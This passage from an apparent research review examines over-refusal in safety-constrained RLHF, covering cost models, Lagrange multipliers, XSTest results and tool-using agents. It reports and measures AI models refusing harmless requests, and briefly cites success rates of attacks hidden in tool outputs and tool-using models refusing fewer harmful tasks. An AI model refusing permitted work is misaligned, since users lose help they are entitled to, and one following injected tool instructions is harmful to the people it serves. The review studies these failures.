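Pandit and colleagues' explanation for the false alarms is also doubtful. They argue that the ranking term can outweigh the safety labels, because five answers have five labels but form ten pairs. In their calculation, one safe answer scores −0.9, and another safe answer ranked as more harmful ends up at about 0.1, on the unsafe side. But the printed Safe RLHF loss includes both answers' labels again for every pair. With one label term for each comparison, the same calculation gives −0.45, which is still safe. If the cost model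 does flag safe answers, sensitivity to particular words is a more plausible cause.

The most useful experiment in the study changes the cost model and the training objective separately. The alternative objective uses a fixed penalty that applies only while average cost exceeds the limit. Human evaluators judged the answers. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful | Safe but not helpful |
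|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 4.8% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 7.3% |
| New classifier | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 9.7% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 3.3% |

Replacing only the cost model produced more answers that were both safe and helpful under either objective. The effect on over-refusal is less clear. Unnecessary refusals would fall in the last column, which doubled with the adjusted multiplier and halved with the fixed penalty, but correct refusals could fall there too. Pandit and colleagues did not count refusals separately in this experiment. The new classifier also scores costs on a different scale, so the swap changed the strength of the penalty as well as the accuracy of the cost model.

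Results on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, suggest that a cost model's false alarms do not always make the trained model refuse. The older cost model classified only 18 of the Safe RLHF model's answers as safe, but human evaluators counted 221 as correct non-refusals. The new method scored 225. One possible reason is that refusing would not have avoided the penalty, because the older cost model also penalised refusals. For example, it marked as unsafe a response that warned against attempting social engineering and called it "dangerous and unethical".

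Pandit and colleagues also compared an adjusted weight between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. The higher weight moved every plotted answer to the safe side, but many became much less helpful. In theory this loss of helpfulness should not happen, because the penalty disappears once average cost is within the limit, and they prove that the best policy under the penalty earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the constraint. The loss probably comes from imperfect training. If one batch of answers exceeds the limit, a weight of 30 can make cost dominate that update.

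### Reusing a cost model or resetting its multiplier

Dai and colleagues released their cost model, and other researchers have reused it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to train Pythia-70m, a language model about a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B. The Lagrange multiplier has a fixed maximum, which limits the damage if the cost model overestimates costs so much that no policy can satisfy the constraint.

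Developers can also keep the cost model and retune only the multiplier, λ. Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and choose among its answers by reward minus λ times cost. To find λ, they sample answers to a small set of prompts and search for the value at which the expected cost meets the limit. The search is simple because expected cost never rises as λ increases.

The right value of the multiplier λ depends on the prompts. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a useful answer or a refusal. The useful answer has a reward of 2 and the refusal 0, but the cost model wrongly assigns the useful answer a cost of 1 and correctly assigns the refusal −1. If each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(reward − λ × cost) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1, the model gives the useful answer 73% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 12% at λ = 2. A multiplier set on mostly dangerous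 prompts could therefore make the model refuse many requests from ordinary users. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the two sets of prompts can affect their method, though they do not report testing this case.

Tests of transfer often measure only harm, so a model that refused every request could do well on them. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), for example, models trained under a cost constraint gave less harmful answers than their starting model on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts absent from the cost model's training data.

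### Over-refusal without a cost model

Over-refusal also occurs in training without a cost model or multiplier. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports it after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation that involves no penalty. Models learn to associate certain content with refusal, and they refuse a harmless request more often the closer it is in meaning to that content.

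Over-refusal is not inevitable. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that spreads safety behaviour more widely across a model's parameters. This method slightly increased over-refusal in Gemma-2-2B-IT but left it unchanged or slightly lower in the other models tested. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that blaming the training method for such refusals is inaccurate and that they have become less prominent.

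The experiments by Dai and Pandit and their colleagues varied the penalty or the cost model alone, but within the same kind of chatbot task. To show that a carried-over cost model causes over-refusal, researchers would need to train copies of one model on a new task, some with the old cost model and some with a new one, and compare how often they refuse harmless requests.

### Tool use and multi-step tasks

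Some researchers have applied multipliers to longer tasks. SafeVLA trains robot models that take images and written instructions as input, with a separate budget for each type of safety cost. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that SafeVLA reduced cumulative cost while maintaining task success, and that the results carried over to some unfamiliar conditions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains similar models inside a learned simulator and raises the multiplier when average safety cost exceeds a budget. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) limits requests, waiting time and failures for agents that browse the web. An overly strict penalty would probably make such an agent give up early, which is different from refusing a request as harmful.

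The most detailed refusal figures for tool-using agents come from a method without a cost model or multiplier. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an explicit refusal action and an optional safety check before each step. Another language model compared pairs of attempts at the same task, and its preferences supplied most of the reward. The researchers then tested the agents on benchmarks with different tools and tasks. The table shows refusals of harmless tasks on AgentHarm and completion of harmless tasks on Agent Security Bench, before and after applying the method.

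| Model | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 34% → 39% | 84% → 79% |
| GPT-4o (no training) | 0% → 19% | 89% → 93% |
| GPT-5 (no training) | 0% → 24% | 98% → 99% |

The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 only the instructions and the refusal action, so refusals can rise without any training. Phi-4 became less cautious but also less safe. Its refusal rate on harmful tasks fell from 94% to 88%, and the success rate of attacks hidden in tool outputs rose from 28% to 39%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking refused more harmless tasks on one benchmark but completed far more on the other, so completion rates are a poor substitute for refusal counts. Most of these figures come from single training runs. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 92% completion over six further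 runs, so its apparent fall to 84% may be due to chance.

Caution learned from plain text can also spread to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers, none of which involved tools. On harmless requests, three combinations of model and training recipe still called tools 94.9% to 99.0% of the time, but Llama-3.2-3B did so only 80.7% of the time, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never did. Each result comes from one run, and the training again used no cost model.

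Access to tools can also make models less cautious. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), models refused fewer harmful tasks once tools were available, and fewer still when the task required a tool action. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a similar drop in models that work with images. One possible explanation in that paper is that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Safety training from chat can therefore leave some tool-using models too cautious and others not cautious enough.

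### Training against over-refusal

A cost limit alone gives a model no reason to answer, since refusing everything usually satisfies the limit. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, therefore train on harmful and harmless prompts together. On harmful prompts, the model earns a capped reward for considering harmful possibilities in its reasoning, and another reward for then giving a safe answer. On harmless prompts, it earns reward for being helpful, so unnecessary refusals earn less. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best trade-off between safety and refusal among the open models of its size that they compared. The method limits how far the model moves from its starting behaviour, but uses no cost limit or adjusted Lagrange multiplier.

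The choice of harmless prompts also affects over-refusal, because general examples may never reveal that a model wrongly refuses some harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* used harmless examples that resemble the content a model has learned to refuse, which substantially reduced over-refusal while preserving defences against attacks.

For tool-using agents, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes FATE, a method that turns an agent's own failures into corrected training examples and selects among them by security, usefulness and over-refusal. *AgentBoundary* (2026) sets an acceptable rate of unsafe actions and reports task success, unsafe actions and over-refusal separately. These measures would show whether an agent stays safe by working carefully or by refusing tasks.
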